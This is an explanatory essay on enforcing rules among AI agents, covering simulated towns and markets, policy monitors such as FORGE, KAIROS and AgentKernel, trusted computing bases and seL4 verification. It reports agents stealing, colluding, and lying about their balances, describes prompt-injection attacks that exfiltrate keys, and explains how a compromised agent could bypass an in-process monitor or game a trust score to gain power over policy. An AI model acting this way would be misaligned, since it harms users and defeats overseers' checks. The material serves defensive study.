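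Rule 5 (nobody deceives anybody) is even harder to enforce. Suppose a seller describes a plated lamp as solid brass, either lying or believing the description. The enforcer's record is the same in both cases, so the enforcer can't tell the lie from the mistake by halting programs, inserting actions or comparing runs. Defining violations by boundaries doesn't help, since ordinary speech crosses none. The enforcer could refer the question to a model-based judge (a language model that decides whether an action breaks a rule), or the founders could settle for a narrower rule. One such rule, "No agent misstates its own balance", is a safety property because the enforcer can compare each statement it sees with the ledger.

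### Preventing violations or punishing them

So far the enforcer has tried to make violations impossible. It could instead punish them after they happen. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this choice through several decades of research on multi-agent systems, where researchers call prevention "regimentation" and use "enforcement" for monitoring and sanctions. To prevent a violation, the enforcer must recognise it before it takes effect. To punish one, the enforcer can wait for evidence, so it can act on violations that no monitor could have blocked, such as a price-fixing deal that comes to light a year later.

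Law-governed interaction, developed by Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu, is mainly a method of prevention, and it doesn't need a central enforcer. Each agent has its own controller, a trusted program that handles all the messages the agent sends and receives. All the controllers apply the same written law. A controller uses the law and a short record of its own agent's past to decide whether to deliver, change or block each message. The law can also create obligations, such as a payment due in ten days, and have the controller act when they come due, much as an edit automaton would. Because each controller tracks only its own agent, this works well for a rule such as "no buyer may have more than five open orders", but less well for a limit on orders across the whole market, which no single controller can count.

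Electronic institutions divide an interaction into scenes and give each agent a role. In an auction scene, for example, a bidder might be able to send only bids, and only while a lot is open. The winner would then move to a payment scene with different permitted messages. The designers specify the roles, the messages and the paths between scenes, and don't need to know how any agent works internally. They can also attach sanctions to rules that can't be enforced just by restricting messages. By 2004 researchers had built AMELI, software for running such institutions.

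Punishment works on a self-interested agent only if breaking the rule doesn't pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of detection, S the penalty and Δπ the gain from the violation. If a seller can gain 100 coins by fixing prices and the enforcer detects 20% of violations, the seller breaks even at a penalty of 500 coins, so the penalty has to be above 500.

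The gain and the chance of detection must cover the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain per round but the chance of detection over a monitoring window, which could last several rounds. If a seller gains 100 coins in each of five rounds and has a 20% chance of being detected over all five, the penalty has to be above 2,500 coins to deter the seller.

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence too. If the enforcer also punishes innocent sellers 5% of the time, fixing prices raises a seller's risk of being penalized by only 15 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed about 667 coins. The seller must also be able to pay. If it has only 300 coins, the enforcer needs to catch more than a third of violations, and even that isn't enough if the seller can abandon its account and open another. The enforcer could require a deposit from every seller, though this would keep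 out poor sellers as well as dishonest ones.

A penalty does not deter an agent that expects to overpower the enforcer before it can impose the penalty. A night watchman would therefore have to prevent attempts to overpower it, even if it could punish lesser offences after they occur.

### A simulated town where crime was possible

Emergence World is a simulated town in which AI agents live for days or weeks under rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compare five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four copies each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models.

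The agents could read the rules in a constitution, in their own instructions, and in the descriptions of the tools they might misuse, but the software did not enforce the rules. Agents had working tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings. The software did block other actions, such as using the library's research tools from anywhere else in town, whatever an agent said or wanted. So the designers could have made theft impossible, but chose to allow it and see what happened.

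Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account, gives the crime counts below. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

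With the same written rules, the number of crimes ranged from zero to 683, so stating a rule doesn't reliably make agents follow it. But the instructions also told agents to keep up their "influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do it, while adding that violence was criminal. The instructions for one role, the intelligence specialist, included "Take what you can". The crime counts may therefore partly measure how each model handled contradictory instructions. Emergence AI reports that agents showed some awareness of being in a simulation, and an agent that suspects this may treat arson as a move in a game.

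The GPT-5-mini town resembles the market with frozen accounts. The town had almost no crime, but its agents didn't do what was needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents pick up the norms of those around them. Agents running on Claude committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, but three crimes in 8,168 actions seems too few to support much of a conclusion. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the agents had begun to restrain one another. A simpler explanation, from Emergence AI's account, is that seven of the ten agents had died. The crime counts for this town also disagree, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 instead of 352.

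The deception figures show how a narrow version of Rule 5 could work. In a typical lie, an agent claimed that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked each of its 81 accusations against the town's records. The records confirmed 39 of them. Another 11 concerned deception that agents had declared to be an experiment, 14 were wrong, and 17 involved claims that the records could not settle. Some of the wrong accusations were against agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

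The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, but its ten agents all survived the full 15 days, so the rate was 0.12 lies per agent per day. The Grok town lasted about four days and had four lies, a rate of at least 0.10. By this measure, agents in the two towns were about equally dishonest.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times but report one representative run of each, and do not claim to have shown what caused the differences. They also didn't compare these towns with one where theft was impossible, so the study can't show how much enforcement would have helped. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) cites the simulation as motivation. In separate tests, Wang reports that tying a safety reviewer's warnings to an automatic halt cut the success rate of attacks on AI agents from 48.3% to 10.8%. Wang did not test Emergence World, so the link is only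 an analogy.

### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared stated rules with enforced ones in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two goods over many rounds. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but each could see past prices, quantities and profits.

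The price of each good was 100 minus half the total output of that good. Each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each good sells about 47 units and the other about 27, at a price of about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they instead divide the market, with each firm making only its cheaper good, each can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800, about 356 more per round. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models come to divide markets this way without any instruction to collude.

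The 2026 study compares three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. In the first, nothing restrained the firms, and in the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the public data for signs of market division and punished firms according to a published "governance graph", which sets out a firm's possible standings and what moves it from one to another. A suspect firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It could also earn back its good standing. The detector was ordinary code with fixed thresholds and used no language model.

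The lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which meets the deterrence condition only if the detector catches at least 56% of violations. The highest fine is the full 1,800, so a detection rate of about 20% is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban, and 1.82 with the governance graph. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the ban, and 5.6% with the graph. The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the score was higher with the ban than without it (3.60 versus 2.93).

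That is fairly strong evidence that punishment changed the firms' behaviour, but it didn't fully deter them. The program issued 427 fines in 90 runs, nearly five per run, and self-interested firms would have had no reason to incur them if the penalties had always outweighed the gains. The graph also sent firms a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to recover it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of the reminders.

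A larger problem is that the study's collusion score depends on how concentrated each market is and how much each firm specialises, which are the same two signs the detector looks for. A firm could learn to avoid those signs without competing any harder.

The score can also be high when customers do well. Lin and colleagues often saw one firm produce about 80 units of a good and the other about 5, a split that counts as severe collusion under the study's formulas. But with 85 units for sale, the price is 57.50, below the 63 that customers would pay if the firms competed. The main results cover concentration, specialisation and profits, but not prices, so they don't show whether customers gained from the fines.

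This experiment also suggests that the precise version of Rule 4 would miss much price-fixing. The firms had no secret signals and divided the market using public information, which a ban on secret signals permits. The governance graph could respond only because it punished a pattern in the results, whatever had produced it.

### Checking each action in advance

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) test prevention instead. Their system, FORGE, checks each action that an AI agent proposes against written rules and blocks any that break them. It also keeps a graph of which messages, files and approvals could have influenced each action, so a rule can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file could have influenced it. Like the ban on price changes after private messages, this restriction is a safety property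 that stands in for a rule about information flow.

In a small test of this rule, an agent instructed not to leak secrets leaked them in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still completed its harmless task every time.

Another test used a rule that is closer to an interaction rule. In a group of AI agents studying the side effects of medicines, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could consult a US government database. Without FORGE, agents consulted the database without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE, they never consulted it without approval. The group reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. When FORGE blocked an agent, the agent received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

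Such explanations can even help agents succeed at more tasks. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE enforced the airline's rules.

Substitutes for an information-flow rule can stop an agent from completing many of its tasks, though. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo's hidden-instruction attacks, using the older model GPT-4o. With only a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. A strict rule against important actions after reading untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 33.2%. More detailed rules, which checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its details came from, let 0.9% of attacks succeed and kept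 completed tasks at 62.5%. Someone had to write those detailed rules for each kind of task, and the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with the simple defence alone.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and has accurate facts about what influenced each action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE doesn't cover an agent that opens its own network connection through a route they haven't connected to the monitor.

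A simulation meets the first condition almost automatically, because the software that runs the world carries out every action in it. Emergence World and the Cournot market therefore can't show how well an enforcer would find violations elsewhere. They also reveal little about agents that set out to defeat the enforcer. A firm in the Cournot market could choose only how much to produce, so it could not bribe the detector, trade under a new name or attack the program that fined it.

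## How much has to be trusted

An agent in a real market would have more ways to beat the enforcer than the firms in the Cournot market. It could attack the enforcer's code or the computer it runs on, or mislead the people who write the rules. The trusted computing base includes all of these, so it is much larger than the enforcer's own code.

### Counting the parts

The page of code that applies Rule 1 (no spending of others' money) protects nobody's coins unless several other things also work.

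| Part of the TCB | How its failure could break Rule 1 |
|---|---|
| Enforcement code | A bug lets a seller spend from the buyer's account |
| Host kernel | Another program on the machine overwrites the ledger |
| Hardware and firmware | The processor fails to keep programs apart, or altered firmware takes control before the kernel starts |
| Compiler | The machine runs instructions that don't match the source code people checked |
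| Storage and its administrators | Someone edits a balance directly |
| Rule authors | A careless rule lets an owner's assistants spend without limit |
| Key holders | Someone who can sign updates installs a different enforcer |

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents with limited access, has a similarly long list of trusted components. The software's TCB includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when approving a request. It also includes any administrator with direct access to the database, because they could alter the records of what the agents did.

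Some trusted parts are easy to overlook. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a way to protect an AI agent's long-term memory from tampering. Its trusted computing base (TCB) includes the channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text, and the code that displays information to the user. The display matters to any enforcer that asks people for approval. If an attacker controls the buyer's screen, the buyer may see a request for 5 coins and approve a payment of 500 coins.

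*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three roles in which people can undo a system's protection. A user can misunderstand a permission request, an administrator can write a policy that allows too much, and a developer can put a bug in the monitor.

### Bugs per thousand lines

At 0.5 defects per thousand lines of code, a 10,000-line microkernel would contain about 5 defects, and the Linux kernel, with 26 million lines, would contain about 13,000. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) takes this rate from the bottom of the published estimates and says the true rate for kernels is probably higher, because kernel code is unusually complex. One estimate of the average was 6 defects per thousand lines, which would mean about 60 in the microkernel and 156,000 in Linux.

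These are averages, so a particular kernel may have more or fewer than five bugs, and many bugs are no use to an attacker. But people have a reasonable chance of finding five or even 60 bugs in a program they can read from beginning to end.

Moving code out of the kernel leaves the code's bugs in place, but an attacker who exploits one gains less access. Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much less.

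### What a smaller kernel would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated as critical in late 2017, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. They asked what each flaw would have done in a hypothetical operating system with all of Linux's functions, built as separate programs on top of seL4. They counted a flaw as eliminated if it could no longer harm an imagined bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the display.

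Two of the three researchers judged each vulnerability independently, and the third settled any disagreements. The researchers assumed the worst that each description allowed. For example, if a description mentioned that an attacker might be able to run arbitrary code, they assumed the attacker could. Three descriptions had too little information to judge, which left 112 vulnerabilities.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Number | Share | Example |
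|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 33 | 29% | A bug in a driver for wireless USB devices, which the application doesn't use |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% | A mistake in managing memory pages, which any kernel has to do |
| Reduced to loss of a service | 19 | 17% | A hijacked network program can drop encrypted messages but can't read them |
| Reduced, with data still at risk | 43 | 38% | Control of the graphics processor lets an attacker change what the user sees |
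| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen flaw lets an attacker rewrite firmware that runs before the kernel |

A microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of the vulnerabilities, and a verified microkernel 40%. All but five of the remaining 67 vulnerabilities would have become less severe.

Nobody built or attacked the hypothetical system, so these figures are judgements by people with a stake in the answer. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser wrote that he had spent about a quarter of a century working on microkernels, culminating in seL4. His co-authors were two undergraduate students. In the comments, he acknowledged that people might overestimate the benefits, because a real system can be harder to keep strictly modular than its designers expect. He thought the risk was low, since engineers already had plenty of experience with such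 systems.

Some of the judgements are hard to check. When a reader asked why the study counted one USB bug as eliminated and another as a threat to the application's data, Heiser answered that the details were difficult to reconstruct after more than five years. The paper also classifies one file-system bug inconsistently, as a loss of service in the text but as both a loss of service and a threat to data in the full table.

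Biggs and colleagues give a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which covers only the small number of cases and not mistakes or bias in judging them. They also suspected a bias in the other direction. The severity scale favours flaws that attackers can exploit remotely, so network bugs may be over-represented, and the imaginary application depended on the network.

The exact percentages deserve only moderate confidence, but the main finding is easier to accept because most of it follows from giving each program less access. For the market, the finding supports keeping rating services and dispute judges outside the enforcer, where their bugs can do less harm. The display and firmware cases also show how much of a system remains exposed even when its kernel is small and correct.

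### Keeping agents away from the monitor

A small monitor is little use if the agents it monitors can alter it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, announced in April 2026, has a policy engine that checks an agent's tool calls before they run (Microsoft, 2026). It can, for instance, limit an agent to 100 calls a minute or require two people to approve a deletion.

The policy engine is normally a library running in the same process as the agents, so they share memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compromised agent could change the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. In that form, the toolkit fails Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends adding containers and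 network restrictions.

According to *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Linux and Open Source Blog, the toolkit can also run in a separate container beside the agent. This solves the shared-memory problem, but the agent must also have no other route to its tools.

The people who set up the toolkit are also in the TCB. If they forget to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action by default, and its dashboard may still show the agents as "governed". In strict mode, it denies every action instead. Even good policies can miss combinations of actions. In Microsoft's example, an agent allowed to read a database and send chat messages can post a customer list in a public channel.

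The toolkit gives each agent a trust score. In the default arrangement that mosiddi describes, an agent that scores at least 900 out of 1,000 gets full system access and can modify policies, which makes it part of the TCB. An agent that planned to cheat would have a good reason to behave well until it reached 900. Operators can change the thresholds, but presumably no score should let an agent rewrite the rules of the enforcer that polices it.

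KAIROS, the monitor for coding agents described earlier, runs outside the virtual machine that contains the agent. The trusted computing base for confining the agent consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine. File changes and network requests reach the monitor in the same form even if they come from a program the agent wrote. Hempel and colleagues measured delays of about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request.

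KAIROS can also wait before deciding. Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a software project, and an attacker's setup guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the policy can't determine whether this one is safe. KAIROS installs the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks the request, and the language model that decides unclear cases then discards the script.

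The agent can't get anything out of the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. The market's escrow gives the enforcer similar control over coins. But when the agent needs the answer to a request before it can continue, KAIROS has to decide on that request at once. Holding actions back also disrupts longer tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. An enforcer can't use this method on a punch or an invasion.

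The benchmarks simulated the agent's tools, so Hempel and colleagues passed the simulated actions to the monitor through an adapter. The attacks therefore tested the monitor's decisions, but not whether an agent could break out of the virtual machine.

### Where to put the judge

Rule 5, which forbids deception, is too vague for ordinary code to check, so the market might use a model-based judge. Researchers disagree about whether to count such models in the TCB. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) includes the model's weights and its basic instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also leaves out classifiers, so the system guarantees what happens after a classifier's verdict, but not that the verdict is correct.

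Much of this disagreement goes away if we count the trusted components for a particular rule. Suppose a language model labels files as secret or public, and ordinary code stops files labeled secret from leaving the company. The code can enforce a rule that every outgoing file must have a label, however badly the model performs. But if the rule is that no secret file may leave, the model is in the trusted computing base (TCB), because the code will let out a payroll file that the model wrongly labels public.

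*AgentKernel* gives two different accounts of its TCB. The formal list contains a registry that issues agents' identities, a local kernel that holds their keys, three adapters that connect agents to models, tools and storage, a Linux feature that blocks forbidden operations, and the cryptography. It includes no language models, but Zou and colleagues later acknowledge that two language-model classifiers are also inside the TCB. One checks incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other decides whether an unclear action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues call the TCB large and say that it "has not been minimized". They ask whether the remaining checks would be good enough without the classifier that judges actions.

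AgentKernel does limit the harm a mistaken classifier can do, because combining policies can only reduce an agent's permissions:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The agent has only the permissions that the developer, the operator and the current context all grant. If the developer allows reading, payments and refunds, the operator allows reading and payments, and the context allows only reading, the agent can only read. A classifier that wrongly approves an action can't give the agent permission to pay. Zou and colleagues leave open who should write these policies and how to resolve conflicts between organisations. They also haven't yet tested the system's speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions.

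Confinement in KAIROS doesn't depend on trusting the judge, since no verdict can let an action bypass the monitor. The judge is still part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for the rule that only authorised actions get out, because it can grant actions that the policy leaves undecided. On AgentDojo without an attack, the policy released 83% of actions directly, so the judge model decided only a minority.

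Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every undecided action. On that benchmark, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 85.1% when the judge model could grant some of those actions. Attacks succeeded about as often in both versions.

The judge did worse in a separate test against attackers who rewrote their instructions over six rounds. With KAIROS, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that succeeded against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised.

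### A judge that is right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. If a seller makes 1,000 independent attempts to deceive buyers, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

If the judge wrongly allows 1% of attempts, ten in 1,000 get through on average, and the chance that at least one has got through passes one half at the 69th attempt. To keep that chance down to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly allow only about one attempt in 100,000.

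Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a test in which instructions alone did much worse than this. The acting model was told to follow safety rules, with no outside check, and received 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. More than one in four adversarial prompts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. A separate judge might be more reliable, but this result is a reason to measure the judge's error rate before relying on it.

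Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge may give the same answer every time it sees the same lie. Suppose a fixed 1% of lies always fool the judge, and a seller picks one lie at random and repeats it 1,000 times. Then either every copy succeeds or none does. The average number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one is 1% instead of 99.996%.

A clever seller whose lie failed would change the wording and learn from each refusal, so later attempts might succeed more often than earlier ones. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can use search and optimisation to find harmless-looking inputs that get past a model. Once the seller found such an input, it could use it repeatedly. The market's founders therefore can't infer from a 1% error rate on ordinary cases how often a determined attacker will succeed.

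The enforcer could freeze a seller's account after three refusals. If the judge's errors were independent, a dishonest seller would have only about a 3% chance of getting a lie through before the freeze. But if the judge also wrongly refused 1% of honest statements, an honest seller making 1,000 statements would get about ten refusals on average, so the enforcer would almost certainly freeze its account too.

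### Vetoes and evidence

One way to keep a model outside the TCB is to let it veto actions but never grant them. A payment would go through only if the policy engine (the ordinary code that applies written rules) allowed it and the model didn't object. An attacker who took over the model could make it object to everything or to nothing, but couldn't use it to spend anyone's coins, because the policy engine would still apply Rule 1.

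Wrongful vetoes would block some of honest agents' trades, and a hostile model could shut down the market. If the model could also veto refunds, it would break Rule 3 by leaving paid orders unsettled, so the enforcer should exempt refunds or let each objection expire unless a person confirms it. The veto also can't replace a judge that permits unclear actions. If KAIROS's model could only veto, the agent would complete no more tasks than under the strict version, which is about half as many as before.

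Another design lets a model supply evidence that a small program checks. For Rule 4, which bans secret price coordination, a seller could submit the program that sets its prices. A model would try to write a proof that the prices never depend on the seller's private messages, and a small proof checker would confirm that each step follows from the last. If the model were wrong or dishonest, the checker would reject its faulty proof. The TCB would therefore exclude the model but include the checker, the exact statement of the rule, and whatever ensures that the seller uses the submitted program.

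This design takes more work to set up, because somebody has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to check. The model may also fail to find a proof for an innocent seller, who would then have to rewrite their program or leave the market. The method couldn't check human traders at all. A seller that set its prices with a language model would have similar trouble, since, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

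A checker may also guarantee less than its users expect. *PerMIT* has machine-checked theorems that hold even if either of two components called "readers" behaves adversarially. But a reader could still confuse values that the user had typed or endorsed, which *PerMIT* counts as a failure of usefulness, not security. A buyer who had typed two sellers' account numbers might consider a payment to the wrong seller a security failure.

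Neither design can enforce Rule 5 in full. With a veto, every lie the model misses still reaches the buyer. The evidence design offers no way to check whether a seller believed a false statement. Even Emergence World's records left some accusations of deception unsettled. Neither design can police price-fixing between human traders who communicate only through public prices. A night watchman would have similar trouble deciding whether a laboratory was studying a virus to make a vaccine or a weapon.

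For rules like these, the founders can adopt a narrower rule, ask people to decide, or accept that the model is in the TCB and limit what its verdicts can do. A wrong verdict that imposes a small, appealable fine does less harm than one that closes an account. Human judges are also in the TCB, so they don't completely solve the problem. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists unsafe approvals made under time pressure among the remaining risks.

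### Identical and varied enforcers

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each judge wrongly allows 1% of attempts and both must approve, independent errors would cut the rate to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 10%. Two copies of the same model could make the same mistakes, which would leave the rate near 1%.

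In KAIROS, Hempel and colleagues combined agents and judges of three sizes on the banking tasks and found no clear penalty for using the same model in both roles. This is only slight evidence, because all three models belonged to one family. The test can't show whether judges from different developers would make different mistakes.

Forethought raises the same problem for the night watchmen that would travel on every space probe. If they were all identical, a single bug could affect the watchmen in every colony, and they would be strong enough to overpower all the colonies. Different designs would avoid this, but each new design would raise the chance that at least one was flawed.

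Suppose 100 colonies each have a watchman, and each watchman design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. On average, one watchman will be flawed, whether the colonies share a single design or use 100 independent ones. With a shared design, there is a 99% chance that every colony is safe and a 1% chance that none is. With independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one watchman is flawed, but losing every colony is practically impossible.

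Whether varied or identical designs are better depends on how far the harm can spread. If a flawed watchman could ruin only its own colony, varied designs would be safer for civilisation as a whole. If a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, identical designs would be safer, with a 1% risk instead of 63%. Forethought wants protection against both kinds of disaster, so neither choice is clearly right.

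Several enforcers could instead share control of one place. If three independent designs each had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and every action needed approval from two of them, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%. This works for a market's ledger, where a small program can count the votes before any coins move, though that program then becomes a shared part of the TCB. It would be harder with night watchmen, because if each one were strong enough to control the colony alone, a flawed one could act without the others' approval.

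Varied designs also do not protect against a mistake in the rules. Forethought suggests that differently built watchmen could all enforce the same policy, but if that policy failed to prohibit one way of destroying the universe, they would all allow it.

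## Proving that the enforcer does nothing more

The page of code that applies Rule 1 is in the trusted computing base because a mistake in it could let a seller spend the buyer's coins. Testers could try a million payments without finding such a mistake. They would be even less likely to find an extra function that nobody thought to look for, such as a routine that copies sellers' messages to the market's owner. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, can rule out both because it covers every possible request instead of a sample.

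### Refinement

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. If B(P) is the set of behaviours of the program P, and B(S) is the set of behaviours that the specification S allows, then P refines S when

B(P) ⊆ B(S)

The program can then do only what the specification allows. If no behaviour in S includes reading a private message, P never reads one. Verification therefore matters for an enforcer's scope as well as its reliability, because people can learn how far the enforcer's powers go by reading the specification instead of the code.

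To prove that code refines its specification, people compare the two step by step. The market's specification might describe the ledger as a plain list of accounts and balances, while the code spreads the same information over several files and a cache. The proof first defines when the two match, for instance when looking up any account in the code gives the balance on the list. It then shows that whenever the two match and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again. If they match at the start, they therefore match after any number of steps.

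When code does only what its specification allows, most rules that hold for the specification also hold for the code, but secrecy can be an exception. Suppose the specification lets the enforcer handle two simultaneous requests in either order. Code that puts the buyer first whenever the buyer has more than 1,000 coins refines this specification, since both orders are allowed. But anyone who sees the order learns something about the buyer's balance. To keep balances secret, the specification has to fix the order, or at least forbid the code from basing it on secret information.

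### A specification for the market

If we leave out disputes, a specification for payments and escrow fits in a small table. In it, n is a positive whole number.

| Request or event | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay n coins from account a to account c | The sender owns a, which holds at least n coins | a loses n coins and c gains n |
| Lock n coins from a for an order | The sender owns a, which holds at least n coins | a loses n coins and the order's lock gains n |
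| Record delivery of an order | The sender is the order's courier | The coins in the lock go to the seller |
| An order's deadline passes | The lock still holds coins | The coins go back to a |
| Any other request | None | None |

If a request meets its condition, the enforcer makes the change and replies "done". Otherwise it changes nothing and replies "refused". In both cases, nothing else changes and the enforcer sends no other message.

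Without the duty to carry out permitted requests, an enforcer that refused everything would meet the specification. Without the last sentence, the enforcer could make the right payment and also close a rival's account. The ban on other messages is needed because a program can do harm without touching the ledger, for example by sending the buyer's order history to a seller.

People can also prove things about the specification itself. The total number of coins should never change, and every row takes coins from one place and puts the same number in another. A proof checker would still reject this argument for the first row, because a and c could be the same account. Suppose the owner of an account with 50 coins pays 10 coins to that same account. If a formal version of the table calculated both new balances from the old one, it would set the balance to 40 and then overwrite it with 60. The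 owner would gain 10 coins, so the row needs another condition, that a and c are different.

The attempted proof exposes this mistake only because somebody thought of checking the total. A program can refine a bad specification perfectly.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues reported the first proof of this kind for a complete general-purpose kernel. The seL4 microkernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages.

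The proof of the seL4 kernel establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in a loop. The proof does not restrict what ordinary programs try to do, so it covers malicious ones too. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 were specific to seL4.

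Ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. An earlier stage of the proof had already led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in a more detailed version of it. The 2009 team attributed about half of these changes to bugs in the design and made the rest to make the proof easier.

The team acknowledged that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. Their answer was that the specification is much shorter and simpler, so people have a better chance of getting it right. They later added proofs that the specification has the security properties people want. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe three of these:

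- Authority confinement means that no program can gain more authority than a written policy gives it. The policy has to meet some conditions, such as not letting separate parts of the system grant each other rights.
- Integrity means that a program can't change anything the policy doesn't authorise it to change.
- Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything the policy doesn't authorise it to learn. To prove it, people have to compare pairs of runs that differ only in the secret.

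The first two proofs together took 10,500 lines and 7.4 person-months, a small fraction of the original effort. They required so little work because the team could work on the specification, and refinement then carried the results over to the code. The confidentiality proof, which Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) published separately, applies to 8,830 lines of C.

If the market's enforcer ran as a program on seL4, the integrity proof would show that a seller's program on the same machine couldn't edit the ledger, but not that the enforcer uses its own access to the ledger properly. Klein and colleagues allow for trusted programs with more authority than the confinement theorem permits. The enforcer would be one of these programs, so people would have to verify it separately.

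### Faults outside the proofs

Every proof about a physical machine rests on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones for the seL4 kernel. The hardware must work as described, and about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long something takes. On some processors, the proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct, because a separate tool checks that the machine instructions match the C code.

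Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical fault that let some programs crash the kernel on certain 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified versions. The kernel could try to clean up the processor's cache for memory that was no longer in use. The proof assumed that cache operations were correct, so it couldn't reveal the fault. The same release fixed a worse problem in an unverified version for Intel-type processors that let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full privileges.

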